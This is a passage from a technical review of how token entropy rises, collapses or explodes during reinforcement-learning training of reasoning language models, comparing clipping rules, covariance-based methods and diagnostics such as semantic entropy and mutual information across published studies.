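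Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, also used advantages, but found generally weak rank correlations between the covariances and the changes in entropy. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model in five ways, including GRPO with one update per batch and with four. At each step they recorded the covariance between each token's log-probability and its advantage, which is the form of the rule for a natural gradient. They also recorded the covariance between the log-probability and the advantage multiplied by the token's probability, which is the form for a plain policy gradient. Both covariances and the entropy changes fluctuated considerably from step to step.

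Jin and colleagues suggest that the optimiser is responsible. The derivation assumes stochastic gradient descent, in which each step is proportional to the current gradient. Language models are usually trained with AdamW, which scales each parameter's step using running averages of past gradients and their squares. With a common setting, the newest gradient makes up a tenth of the running average of gradients, so most of each step comes from earlier batches. The covariance at one step could therefore correlate poorly with the entropy change at that step, even if the two agreed well over 50 steps.

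The optimiser is unlikely to be the only cause. At least three other differences between the rule and this kind of test could weaken the correlation:

- The rule uses the covariance over all possible tokens at one position, but GRPO gives an advantage only to the token it sampled. A covariance over sampled tokens mixes many positions. It can be positive simply because correct rollouts contain more routine, near-certain tokens, whose updates barely affect entropy.
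- All positions share the same parameters, so an update on one token also moves logits elsewhere. Wang, Xie and colleagues leave this out of their own analysis and describe a rigorous treatment of it as an open problem.
- The rule describes a fixed text, but the policy's texts change. If half of the rollouts average 0.4 nats and half average 0.1, the overall average is 0.25. If the second kind grows to 80% of rollouts, the average drops to 0.16, even if no next-token distribution has changed.

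Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, avoided the first two problems, and did not need to account for the optimiser, because they measured the logit changes between neighbouring checkpoints directly. They used these changes to calculate the covariance over the full vocabulary. The data came from 11 runs, not counting one that failed, with six training methods and Qwen models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. The rule predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 transitions. The rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.986, and the median error was 12.7%. The slope of measured against predicted changes was 0.993, so the predictions were also about the right size.

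| Test | What stands in for the logit changes | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Advantages | Training steps | Close match |
| Jin and colleagues | Advantages, with and without weighting by probability | Single training steps | Weak correlations |
| Yu and colleagues | Measured differences between checkpoints | Neighbouring checkpoints | Rank correlation of 0.986 |

The third result is the most precise, but it tests the least. Given the logit changes, the rule must hold approximately if those changes are small. Yu and colleagues show that it still works over the much longer interval between checkpoints, where it could have failed. They don't show that advantages explain the logit changes, and their method can't forecast entropy because it needs the later checkpoint. They used only one random seed and one model family.

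The tests support the step from logits to entropy much better than the step from advantages to logits, so developers can't count on the covariance between log-probabilities and advantages to predict the next change in entropy.

### Removing tokens from the update

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested the cause more directly by leaving certain tokens out of training and measuring how entropy changed. They chose the tokens by the sign of S, which shows whether a token's probability is above or below exp(−H). In rewarded rollouts, training on tokens above this threshold should lower entropy, and leaving them out made entropy rise uncontrollably. Leaving out the tokens below the threshold made entropy fall continuously. Both effects were reversed in penalised rollouts, as the formula predicts.

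These runs used Adam, an optimiser closely related to AdamW, and models that share parameters across all positions. Neither complication reversed the predicted direction when the intervention was this strong. This suggests that Jin and colleagues' weak correlations reflect the difficulty of measuring small changes at single steps more than they count against the mechanism.

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the full formula, including the advantage. When they kept only the updates predicted to raise entropy, entropy held steady or grew, but the model learned less from the reward. When they kept only the updates predicted to lower entropy, reward improved quickly at first, but entropy fell fast and the model explored less later on. The updates that lower entropy therefore also produce much of the learning, and simply blocking them would reduce reward as well.

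A milder intervention can avoid this drawback. Wang, Xie and colleagues removed only the tokens with the most extreme scores, and only from penalised rollouts. Entropy then fell less than in standard GRPO. On 500 held-out mathematics problems, a 14-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 53.0% to between 60.4% and 61.9%, depending on the variant. A 7-billion-parameter model gained less than 2 percentage points.

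### How clipping shifts the balance

Clipping changes entropy because it restricts unlikely tokens far more than likely ones. Wang, Xie and colleagues cite statistics from *DAPO* showing that clipped tokens typically have probabilities of at most about 0.15.

The upper clipping limit pushes entropy down because it cuts off rewards for unlikely tokens, and those rewards would raise entropy. The lower limit pushes entropy up because it cuts off penalties on unlikely tokens, which would lower entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirmed both effects in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on random rewards and a 3-billion-parameter one trained on true rewards, averaging over three seeds for each setting. Jin and colleagues found that the limits moved entropy in the same directions in their 7-billion-parameter model.

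A developer can therefore change how entropy develops during training by moving either clipping limit, without changing the reward. So two runs with different clipping limits aren't comparable on entropy alone, even if they share the same model, data and reward.

### When the reward carries no information

Random rewards show how much of the change in entropy comes from the algorithm itself. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems but gave each rollout a reward of 0 or 1 at random, with equal probability. The advantages are then unrelated to the tokens' probabilities, so the expected covariance is zero and the rule predicts no change in entropy. In their runs, however, entropy rose without clipping and fell steadily with the standard clipping limits.

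The rise without clipping comes from an effect that the rule leaves out. The rule is a first-order approximation, which treats entropy as a straight line over each small step. Random updates push a token's log-odds up as often as down, and on a straight line these changes would cancel. But entropy is curved, so they don't cancel completely. The result depends on the starting distribution, as an example with two options shows:

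- If both options have probability 0.5, entropy is at its maximum of 0.69 nats. Moving the log-odds by 1 in either direction lowers it to 0.58, so random updates can only reduce entropy.
- If one option has probability 0.05, entropy is 0.20 nats. Raising that option's log-odds by 1 increases entropy by 0.18, while lowering them by 1 reduces it by only 0.10. Random updates therefore raise entropy on average.

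Chen, Li and colleagues calculate that, with two options, entropy falls on average if both probabilities are between 0.176 and 0.824, and rises if they are more unequal. Language models are nearly certain of the next token at many positions, which is consistent with the rise in entropy in the unclipped runs. The theorem gives the average effect of a single small update, so it is more useful for explaining why entropy can rise than for predicting by how much.

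With clipping on, the balance changed even though clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%. Such a small share can matter because the other updates nearly cancel and updates on unlikely tokens have large effects on entropy. The upper limit must have had more effect than the lower one in these runs, possibly because the usual limits of 1.2 and 0.8 aren't symmetrical in log-probability. A token reaches the upper limit after its log-probability rises by 0.18, but reaches the lower limit only after it falls by 0.22, so clipping cuts off rewards sooner than penalties.

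Switching clipping off is a risky way to keep entropy up. In a second model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in the first 100 steps without clipping. Around step 150, the gradients became extremely large and accuracy dropped sharply.

Accuracy can rise even under random rewards, and researchers disagree about why. One earlier explanation was that clipping favours answers the model already finds likely, including ones it memorised from the benchmark. Chen, Li and colleagues reject this for their Qwen runs, because accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. They argue that wrongly assigned rewards do less harm to stronger models. When they trained the same Qwen model on harder competition problems, its accuracy fluctuated and improved little.

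Random rewards could also serve as a control. A developer who sees entropy fall during training could repeat the first few hundred steps with the same settings but coin-flip rewards. If entropy falls about as fast, clipping and the starting distribution may account for most of the decline, and the decline is weak evidence of what the model has learned from the reward.

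## What entropy collapse looks like in real training runs

In many published runs, token entropy drops steeply in the first few hundred updates and then stays close to zero. *DAPO* gave one of the first detailed accounts of this in March 2025. Its team was trying to match a DeepSeek model that scored 47% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 mathematics competition problems, but their first GRPO run, with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, reached only 30%. Entropy had fallen quickly, and some groups contained nearly identical responses. Entropy also fell quickly when the team used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm from which GRPO takes its clipping rule.

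Cui and colleagues then found the pattern in eleven base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They trained the models on mathematics and coding problems without a drift penalty. Entropy fell sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero, while accuracy on held-out problems rose quickly and levelled off. On average, most of both changes came early:

| Gradient step | Share of total entropy loss | Share of total accuracy gain |
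|---|---|---|
| 200 of 2,400 | 73% | 76% |
| 800 of 2,400 | 94% | 93% |

Only about 7% of the improvement in accuracy came in the last two thirds of training. The figures are percentages of each run's total change, so they show when accuracy improved but not by how much.

### A fitted law with a ceiling

Cui and colleagues also plotted held-out accuracy against token entropy. For each model and dataset, the points lay close to a curve:

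R = −a exp(H) + b

In the equation R = b − a exp(H), R is accuracy, H is token entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to the run. At zero entropy, exp(H) is 1, so accuracy can't rise above b − a. If a = 0.3 and b = 0.8, accuracy is 31% at an entropy of 0.5 nats, 47% at 0.1 nats and 50% at zero. A run that has reached 0.1 nats could then gain only about three more percentage points, however long it continued. Cui and colleagues describe this as the policy trading entropy for reward.

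When fitted to the first 36 steps of several Qwen2.5 runs, the curve predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. Three training algorithms gave the same curve for one model. The curve's parameters, a and b, changed smoothly with model size.

A good fit doesn't show that accuracy depends on entropy. Both quantities change quickly and then level off on nearly the same schedule, so plotting one against the other gives a smooth curve even if neither affects the other. The exponential shape adds little evidence either, because between 0 and 0.5 nats exp(H) stays within about 6% of its range of a straight line. Cui and colleagues warn that the law may not be universal, because researchers who used other starting models or data from other policies saw different entropy patterns.

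Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, later derived a formula of the same form:

1. They assume a drift penalty with coefficient β. The best policy then gives each output its reference probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.
2. During training, the policy passes through versions with a smaller multiplier. If rewards are 0 or 1, the KL divergence between the best policy and the current one depends only on their two accuracies. If the best policy is always correct, the divergence is −ln R.
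3. The exponential of this divergence is 1/R, which is close to 2 − R when R is near 1.
4. Under a particular learning-rate schedule, the divergence is roughly the current entropy minus a constant. This makes exp(H) a linear function of accuracy.

These assumptions fit the original runs badly. Cui and colleagues used no drift penalty, and their 7-billion-parameter models averaged an accuracy of about 0.4. The approximation in step 3 is poor at that accuracy, where it gives 1.6 instead of 2.5, but good at 0.9, where it gives 1.10 instead of 1.11. The best policy in the derivation is always correct, so the derivation also can't explain why a run would level off far below full accuracy.

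### Accuracy gains without a fall in entropy

If the law held for every training method, a policy that kept its initial entropy could hardly improve. Jin and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model from their study of the covariance rule. They added an entropy bonus to the training objective. At every step, they raised the bonus's coefficient if the model's entropy was below its initial value of 0.37 nats and lowered it if entropy was above that value.

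Entropy dropped at first, then recovered and fluctuated around the target, while accuracy kept rising. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 20.4% before training to 45.4%. With standard GRPO, it reached 45.0%, and entropy ended at 0.018 nats. The model could therefore improve about as much without losing most of its entropy.

Across the 19 training variants that Jin and colleagues compared, final entropy ranged from 0.015 to 0.88 nats, a factor of about 60, but average accuracy ranged only from 42.2% to 45.7%. The runs with the lowest and highest entropy scored almost the same, 42.3% and 42.7%. The fitted curve may describe how plain GRPO goes from its starting point to its plateau, but it doesn't set a limit for other methods.

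Low entropy did hurt performance when the model got many attempts. The four runs that ended below 0.02 nats had average pass@64 scores between 67.7% and 71.3%, compared with 72.0% to 75.8% for the eight runs that ended above 0.19. Two of the four low-entropy runs more than doubled the model's accuracy on a single attempt but left it solving slightly fewer problems in 64 attempts than before training, when it scored 68.3%.

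### What speeds up the fall

Jin and colleagues changed one part of training at a time to see what affected entropy. Their standard run used clipping limits of 0.2 on both sides and four updates per batch of rollouts.

| Change to the standard run | Final entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.018 |
| Two updates per batch | 0.023 |
| One update per batch | 0.118 |
| Upper clipping limit raised to 0.28 | 0.539 |
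| Lower clipping limit widened to 0.28 | 0.016 |
| Lower clipping limit tightened to 0.12 | 0.047 |
| No clipping | 0.067 |
| Only tokens with advantages of zero or more | 0.015 |
| Only tokens with advantages of zero or less | 0.884 |

Repeated updates on the same rollouts amplify the existing trend in entropy. More updates made entropy fall faster with the standard clipping limits and rise faster with the upper limit at 0.28. Clipping has no effect when there is only one update per batch, so the table also shows roughly how clipping and extra updates combine. Going from one update to four without clipping lowered final entropy from 0.118 to 0.067, and adding the standard clipping lowered it to 0.018. The extra updates raised training reward but added less than one percentage point to average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks, and pass@64 fell from 74.4% to 71.3%.

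Less varied training data also lowered entropy. Jin and colleagues drew subsets of different sizes from about 17,000 problems, either at random or by a clustering method meant to reduce variety. Smaller subsets led to lower entropy, but they also repeat each problem more often, so the drop could reflect repetition as well as lower variety. Subsets of equal size give a cleaner comparison, and the clustered ones led to lower entropy at every size except one. Low variety did little harm to accuracy, and a model trained on 616 problems performed about as well as one trained on the full set.

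The largest contrast in the table is between training on rewarded tokens and training on penalised ones. Hao and colleagues ran the same comparison and also found that entropy collapsed rapidly when training on only correct rollouts and stayed high when training on only incorrect ones. Jin and colleagues conclude that rewarded tokens are the main cause of collapse. They reason that the policy samples likely tokens more often, so rewards mostly go to tokens that are already likely.

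Sampling likely tokens more often doesn't by itself explain a decline in entropy, because the rarer updates on unlikely tokens offset it. Clipping may explain the rest. The upper clipping limit applies only to positive advantages and pushes entropy down, while the lower limit applies only to negative advantages and pushes it up. Repeating the positive-only and negative-only runs without clipping would test this explanation.

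### Overconfidence

As entropy collapses, a model's confidence becomes a poorer guide to whether its answer is right. Jin and colleagues found that before training, correct responses generally had a higher average log-probability per token than incorrect ones. After GRPO, both averages had risen and the gap had narrowed. A negative entropy coefficient, which rewards low entropy, strengthened both effects, and positive coefficients weakened them. Because the researchers varied the coefficient deliberately, this is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation would be.

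Part of the link is arithmetic, though. The average log-probability of sampled tokens estimates minus the entropy, so it must rise when entropy collapses. The collapse also limits the gap between the averages for correct and incorrect responses. If both averages lie between −0.05 and 0, they can't differ by 0.2, however well the model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. A ranking measure such as AUC would avoid this problem because it ignores the size of the gap.

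### Clip-higher, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Researchers have tried to prevent collapse by acting on particular tokens, and the results are also evidence about its cause. *DAPO* introduced clip-higher, which raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28. It keeps the lower limit at 0.8 because reducing it would push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero. The effect of the higher upper limit compounds over batches. A token with probability 0.01 that rises to its limit on every batch needs 22 batches to pass 0.5 under the old limit and 16 under the new one.

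Clip-higher raised entropy and made the samples more varied, but it contributed little to *DAPO*'s improvement. The team added its techniques one after another. Ignoring rollouts that hit the length limit raised the AIME score by six points to 36%, and clip-higher then raised it to 38%. The last addition replaced prompts that the policy always solved or always failed, which provide no learning signal, and raised the score from 42% to 50%. These gains may depend on the order of the additions, but the last one suggests that such prompts caused much of the trouble. A developer can deal with them without changing entropy.

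Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, both from Cui and colleagues, use the covariance rule to choose which tokens to restrict. For each token in a batch, they calculate

(log-probability − batch average) × (advantage − batch average)

Updating on a token with a large positive product should lower entropy. Clip-Cov picks a random 0.02% of tokens from those with products between 1 and 5 and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov takes the tokens with the largest products, between 0.02% and 0.2% of the batch, and penalises the policy for moving away from the probabilities it gave them when it generated the rollouts. Changing the update for so few tokens can affect entropy because their products are much larger than the rest. In the first step of one run, the product averaged 5.65 for the top 0.02% of tokens and 0.003 across all tokens.

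Cui and colleagues say that likely tokens with high advantages lower entropy, but few such tokens can have products this large. If average entropy is 0.4 nats, the average log-probability is about −0.4, so even a token with probability 1 is only 0.4 above the average. The largest possible advantage in a group of eight is 2.65, so the product for such a token is at most about 1.1. A token with probability 0.01 in a failed rollout with an advantage of −1 has a product of 4.2. On these figures, Clip-Cov mostly removes penalties on unlikely tokens.

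Jin and colleagues also tried leaving out the same share of tokens at random from those with positive advantages, instead of choosing them by covariance. Entropy ended at 0.058 nats, compared with 0.209 for Clip-Cov and 0.018 for standard GRPO. Choosing tokens by covariance preserved more entropy, but removing some rewards at random also helped. Collapse seems to depend on both rewards and penalties, and reducing either can slow it.

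The effects on accuracy differ between the two studies. The table gives each study's average benchmark score, in percent:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B (Cui and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-32B (Cui and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (Jin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 45.0 |
| Clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | 44.0 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 45.0 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 43.5 |

The studies used different benchmarks, so only scores within a column are comparable. The averages Cui and colleagues report differ somewhat from the simple means of their seven benchmark scores. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Clip-Cov has a higher simple mean than KL-Cov (41.7% versus 41.1%).

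The 32-billion-parameter result is the strongest evidence that preventing collapse can help. KL-Cov scored 6.4 points above GRPO, with gains of about 15 points on each of two AIME tests, and kept improving after plain GRPO had run out of entropy and plateaued. But higher entropy may not have caused the improvement, because KL-Cov and Clip-Cov also change what the model learns from each batch. KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high as the GRPO baseline did, yet Cui and colleagues found no relationship between the entropy level they maintained and performance. In the study by Jin and colleagues, the same two methods raised entropy about as much without improving average accuracy, although pass@64 rose from 71.3% to 75.8% with Clip-Cov and 74.4% with KL-Cov.

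Clip-Cov doesn't guarantee a stable run either. *What Broke & Why* reports that it slows some collapses but doesn't prevent them. In a run by Yu and colleagues, the score of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% to 0.2% on a mathematics benchmark within 400 steps.

Hao and colleagues found that two methods meant to preserve entropy made it collapse faster than standard GRPO did. Both methods give larger advantages to high-entropy tokens, on the theory that the model explores at these tokens. Updates on high-entropy tokens tend to change entropy more, in either direction, so larger advantages speed up a decline that is already under way.

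### Rounding errors and entropy over the whole run

In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) traced part of the fall in entropy to rounding. Common training systems round the log-probabilities used for clipping to BF16, a 16-bit format that covers a wide range but keeps few significant digits. Near −4.6, the log-probability of a token at 0.01, neighbouring BF16 values are 0.031 apart, about a sixth of the 0.18 rise that takes a token to the upper clipping limit. Near −0.1, the spacing is only 0.0005, so rounding affects unlikely tokens most.

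Petrenko and colleagues prove that this rounding makes the probability ratio slightly too high on average, because the exponential function magnifies upward errors more than downward ones. Tokens therefore reach the upper limit too early and the lower limit too late. Both shifts lower entropy, and the team measured both in practice.

The average error is tiny, roughly 0.01% for a token with probability 0.01, so the theorem alone can't account for a large effect. The experiment is more convincing. Petrenko and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with *DAPO*'s clipping limits on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent completes tasks by operating simulated apps. Entropy collapsed, but when they stopped rounding the log-probabilities and switched training to FP16, a 16-bit format with finer spacing, it rose rapidly. They made both changes together, so we can't tell how much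 each contributed. Still, the same algorithm with the same clipping limits can produce opposite entropy curves depending on the number format. They point out that some earlier reports of collapse may have been artefacts of numerical precision.

In a comparison of algorithms, entropy fell by nearly 90% under GRPO, which went over each batch twice, and by considerably less under RLOO, which made a single update per batch. After the switch to FP16, a 32-billion-parameter model trained using RLOO with no explicit entropy control set the highest score on AppWorld at the time, 79% on the normal test set and 71% on the harder one.

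Petrenko and colleagues argue that entropy over the whole run matters more than its final value. When the entropy of two runs differed only in the last steps of training, they performed almost equally well. They also show that a checkpoint's accuracy rises with the total entropy accumulated by then. This correlation is partly automatic, because accumulated entropy can only grow during a run and accuracy usually grows too. It would be fairer to compare checkpoints from different runs at the same step.

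Their test of further training is better evidence. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, took the best checkpoint and continued training on AppWorld, then repeated the test in the opposite order. With GRPO, the model started the second stage with little entropy and learned poorly. It did better with *DAPO*'s limits and best with REPO, their own method, which lowers the advantages of likely tokens and raises those of unlikely ones to hold entropy near its initial level. The curves average three random seeds. So low entropy may do little harm on the task where it developed but still make the next task harder to learn.

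### Entropy that grows until outputs are noise

The opposite failure is entropy explosion, in which entropy grows until much of the output is random. Cui and colleagues produced it by adding a fixed entropy bonus to the objective. Coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable but gave no better accuracy than other methods, and doubling it to 0.01 caused an explosion. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes fixed coefficients as brittle and reports that an adaptive bonus works but needs a carefully chosen target.

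Hao and colleagues trained models with a range of values for each clipping limit and found that raising the upper limit could make entropy rise instead of fall. Clip-higher, which raises the upper limit, has no mechanism to stop the rise once it starts. Cui and colleagues found that clip-higher improved performance early in training but later became unstable, and accuracy levelled off and then declined. Petrenko and colleagues also saw entropy grow out of control in some runs with *DAPO*'s limits. To prevent this, they adjust the upper limit after every iteration, lowering it when entropy is above its initial value and raising it when entropy is below.

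High entropy does the most damage at tokens that should be nearly certain. If each routine token has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, an output of 1,000 such tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one error. Code is especially sensitive to small errors, which may explain a result from Jin and colleagues, who trained models only on mathematics but also tested them on coding. The GRPO model, which had very low entropy, solved 12.4% of the coding problems. The clip-higher model solved 5.9%, and the model trained only on penalties solved 3.6%, no more than before training.

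Entropy can rise without reasoning becoming more varied. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) examined a run with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in which clip-higher had prevented entropy collapse but performance still stalled. At step 20, the high-entropy tokens included many words such as "wait" and "perhaps". By steps 80 to 200, words from fixed reasoning templates, such as "so" and "let", had largely replaced them. Average entropy alone would not have shown this loss of variety.

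The way the loss is averaged can also let entropy grow. GRPO originally averaged over the tokens in each rollout and then over rollouts, so a token in a 10,000-token rollout counted a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token rollout. *DAPO* reports that very long rollouts often contained gibberish and repetition, which this averaging penalised too weakly, and that entropy and response length rose to unhealthy levels. Giving every token equal weight made the growth in length healthier and training more stable, and added one point to the AIME score.

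### Repeated eruptions in agent training

Entropy can also alternate between falling and rising within a run. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) describes this in agents, which act over many steps instead of giving a single answer. Entropy first declines, as it does in mathematics training, then repeatedly spikes and subsides, often for the rest of the run. During the spikes, reward tends to stagnate or fall, and degenerate text appears in the outputs. A sudden rise in an agent's entropy is therefore not a reliable sign that the policy has begun to explore again.

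Agent training doesn't always show this pattern. Petrenko and colleagues report a lasting collapse under GRPO on AppWorld, which also requires an agent to act over many steps. However, their curves average several runs, and averaging would flatten eruptions that came at different steps in different runs. A developer looking for cycles therefore needs to plot each run separately. Measuring entropy only at widely spaced checkpoints could also miss eruptions that begin and end between measurements.

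## What entropy does not show

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability, but not whether the outputs are correct or how they differ. Suppose a policy has twenty equally likely outputs for a prompt, and four of them are correct. Its sequence entropy is ln 20 (3.00 nats), and its success rate is 20%. If training leaves only the four correct outputs, all equally likely, entropy falls to ln 4 (1.39 nats) and the success rate rises to 100%. If training instead leaves one correct output and three wrong ones, also equally likely, entropy falls to the same value, but the success rate is only 25%.

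### Entropy by outcome and method

Yu and colleagues, whose covariance test linked logit changes to entropy, also split sequence entropy into parts that distinguish these two runs. If p is the success rate on a prompt, then

H(output) = h(p) + p × H(output | success) + (1 − p) × H(output | failure)

Here h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the uncertainty about whether an output will succeed. The other two terms are the entropies of the successful and failed outputs, each weighted by how often that outcome occurs. The split is exact if the checker is deterministic.

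| Part of the entropy (nats, rounded) | Before training | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about success | 0.50 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Spread among successes, weighted | 0.28 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Spread among failures, weighted | 2.22 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Total | 3.00 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

After the first run, all of the remaining entropy is spread among correct outputs. After the second, none of it is.

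The spread among successes has two parts of its own, because correct solutions can use different methods or put the same method in different words:

H(output | success) = H(method | success) + average H(wording | method)

Four equally likely correct outputs have 1.39 nats of entropy whether they use four methods or one method in four wordings. The exponential of the entropy over methods gives the effective number of methods, which is four in the first case and one in the second. Yu and colleagues count only solutions with valid reasoning, since checking only the final answer would also admit flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right number. Losing methods leaves the policy with fewer alternatives on problems where its most likely method fails, while losing only wordings should do little harm.

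A measure that is easier to compute groups outputs by their final answer. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses the entropy over these groups, called semantic entropy, to order training problems from easy to hard. In the opening example, semantic entropy would be zero after the first run and 1.39 nats after the second if the three wrong answers all differ. But it is also zero for a policy that always gives the same wrong answer. And because all correct solutions fall into one group, it can't detect when a policy stops using one of several solution methods.

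### Six training objectives compared

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six objectives: GRPO, *DAPO*'s version of GRPO, Clip-Cov, KL-Cov, EP-GRPO (which adjusts advantages according to token entropy) and GTPO (a variant of GRPO that limits the growth of entropy). Each run made one pass over the same 8,000 problems, with eight rollouts per problem and a single random seed.

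Accuracy did not follow the order of entropy. The clearest case is GTPO, whose entropy was close to zero after a quarter of the training. The table shows results on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems:

| Model and measure | Before training | GRPO | GTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, one answer per problem | 48.6% | 63.8% | 61.0% |
| 3B, pass@64 | 92.8% | 93.0% | 85.6% |
| 7B, one answer per problem | 36.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% |
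| 7B, pass@64 | 94.8% | 93.0% | 89.6% |

GTPO did nearly as well as GRPO with one answer per problem, but with 64 attempts it did worse than every other trained model of the same size with a reported score. So near-zero entropy was a poor guide to single-answer accuracy, but it did coincide with worse results on repeated attempts, as in the experiments by Jin and colleagues.

The evidence from the other objectives is weaker. Clip-Cov had the highest average over five benchmarks at 3 billion parameters, despite ending with one of the lowest entropies, and KL-Cov had the highest average at 7 billion. But Clip-Cov's 3.3-point lead over GRPO comes mostly from six more correct answers on competition tests of 30 or 40 problems. With one seed per objective, another set of runs could easily produce a different ranking. The GTPO result is more convincing because the difference in entropy was very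 large and the test had 500 problems.

Yu and colleagues also compared the token entropy of successful and failed outputs on a fixed set of 200 prompts. Failed outputs had higher average entropy in all 12 trained models. Harder prompts produce more failures, so difficulty could explain this difference. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only prompts with at least eight outputs of each kind, which left 40 to 57 prompts per model. Failed outputs still had higher entropy in all 12 models, and the confidence intervals excluded equality in all but the two GTPO models.

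If successful outputs have lower token entropy than failed ones, average entropy can fall as successes replace failures, even if neither group becomes less varied. A developer can check for this by logging average entropy separately for successful and failed outputs, which takes no extra sampling.

Yu and colleagues measured the loss of methods by grouping the valid solutions according to their core strategy, and had people audit the grouping. The effective number of methods fell in every trained model. The 3-billion-parameter EP-GRPO model kept 99.9% of the original number, while the GTPO models kept 83.7% and 85.9%. If the original model had three effective methods for a problem, keeping 84% would leave about 2.5.

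Models that kept more methods tended to have higher pass@64, with a rank correlation of 0.81 across six models with 3 billion parameters and 1.00 across five with 7 billion. A perfect ranking of five models would happen by chance once in 120 tries, so the link deserves attention, but Yu and colleagues rightly call it exploratory. Excluding GTPO, the trained models of each size were within 2.4 points of one another on pass@64. The team also did not measure how varied the wording was, so the results don't show how much of the lost entropy reflected less varied wording alone.

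### Template collapse

Entropy is usually measured one prompt at a time, so it also doesn't show whether the output depends on the prompt. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes agents whose reasoning varies from one rollout to the next but hardly depends on the prompt. The paper calls this template collapse.

Suppose there are four equally common prompts. One policy has four lines of reasoning for each prompt, sixteen in total, and picks one of the relevant four at random. Another has four general-purpose templates and picks one at random whatever the prompt is. For any single prompt, both policies have an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Mutual information, which measures how much the reasoning reveals about the prompt it came from, tells them apart:

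I(prompt; reasoning) = H(reasoning) − H(reasoning | prompt)

The mutual information between prompt and reasoning is the entropy of the reasoning pooled across all prompts, minus the average entropy for a single prompt. Suppose two policies both average 1.39 nats per prompt, but the pooled entropy is 2.77 nats for the first and 1.39 for the second. The first policy then has 1.39 nats of mutual information (calculated before rounding), and the second has 0, which means its reasoning does not depend on the prompt. Logged entropy corresponds to the per-prompt average, which is the same for both policies, so no threshold on it could detect this problem.

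Wang and colleagues estimate mutual information from the rollouts that training already generates. They calculate how probable each piece of reasoning is after its own prompt and after every other prompt in the batch. If the reasoning responds to the prompt, it should be more probable after its own prompt than after the others. The simplest measure is the share of reasoning pieces for which the correct prompt gives the highest probability. With eight prompts per batch, pure templates would bring this share down to 12.5%. A high share is less informative, because a template with one number copied from the prompt could also be easy to match to that prompt.

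The team trained mainly a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, on tasks such as web shopping and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Estimated mutual information fell well before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. The team then compared runs with different entropy bonuses, drift penalties and rules for selecting prompts. The best measure of mutual information had a rank correlation of +0.39 with the success rate, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy.

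Mutual information was therefore the better guide, but a correlation of 0.39 leaves most of the variation in performance unexplained. Some of that correlation may also come from the prompt selection, which tended to raise both mutual information and success. In one comparison, training on only the best and worst rollouts for each prompt lowered the mutual information measure from 0.83 to 0.20, yet success on Sokoban rose from 12.9% to 16.8%.

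Wang and colleagues attribute template collapse to prompts whose rollouts earn similar rewards. On these prompts the reward gives little direction, while the drift penalty and entropy bonus push just as hard as on any other prompt. Since neither depends on what the prompt asks, they gradually erase the differences between prompts. To test this, the team ranked Sokoban prompts by how much their rewards varied and trained four separate models, each on one quarter of the prompts:

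| Variation in rewards | Success rate | Mutual information measure | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest quarter | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

Entropy was almost as high in the bottom row as in the top one, although the success rate was about half. Because the researchers chose which prompts each model saw, this is stronger causal evidence than the correlations. But less reward variation also means a weaker learning signal, which would lower success with or without templates. The explanation also depends on a drift penalty or an entropy bonus, so it applies less clearly to runs that use neither.

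### The dispute over pass@k

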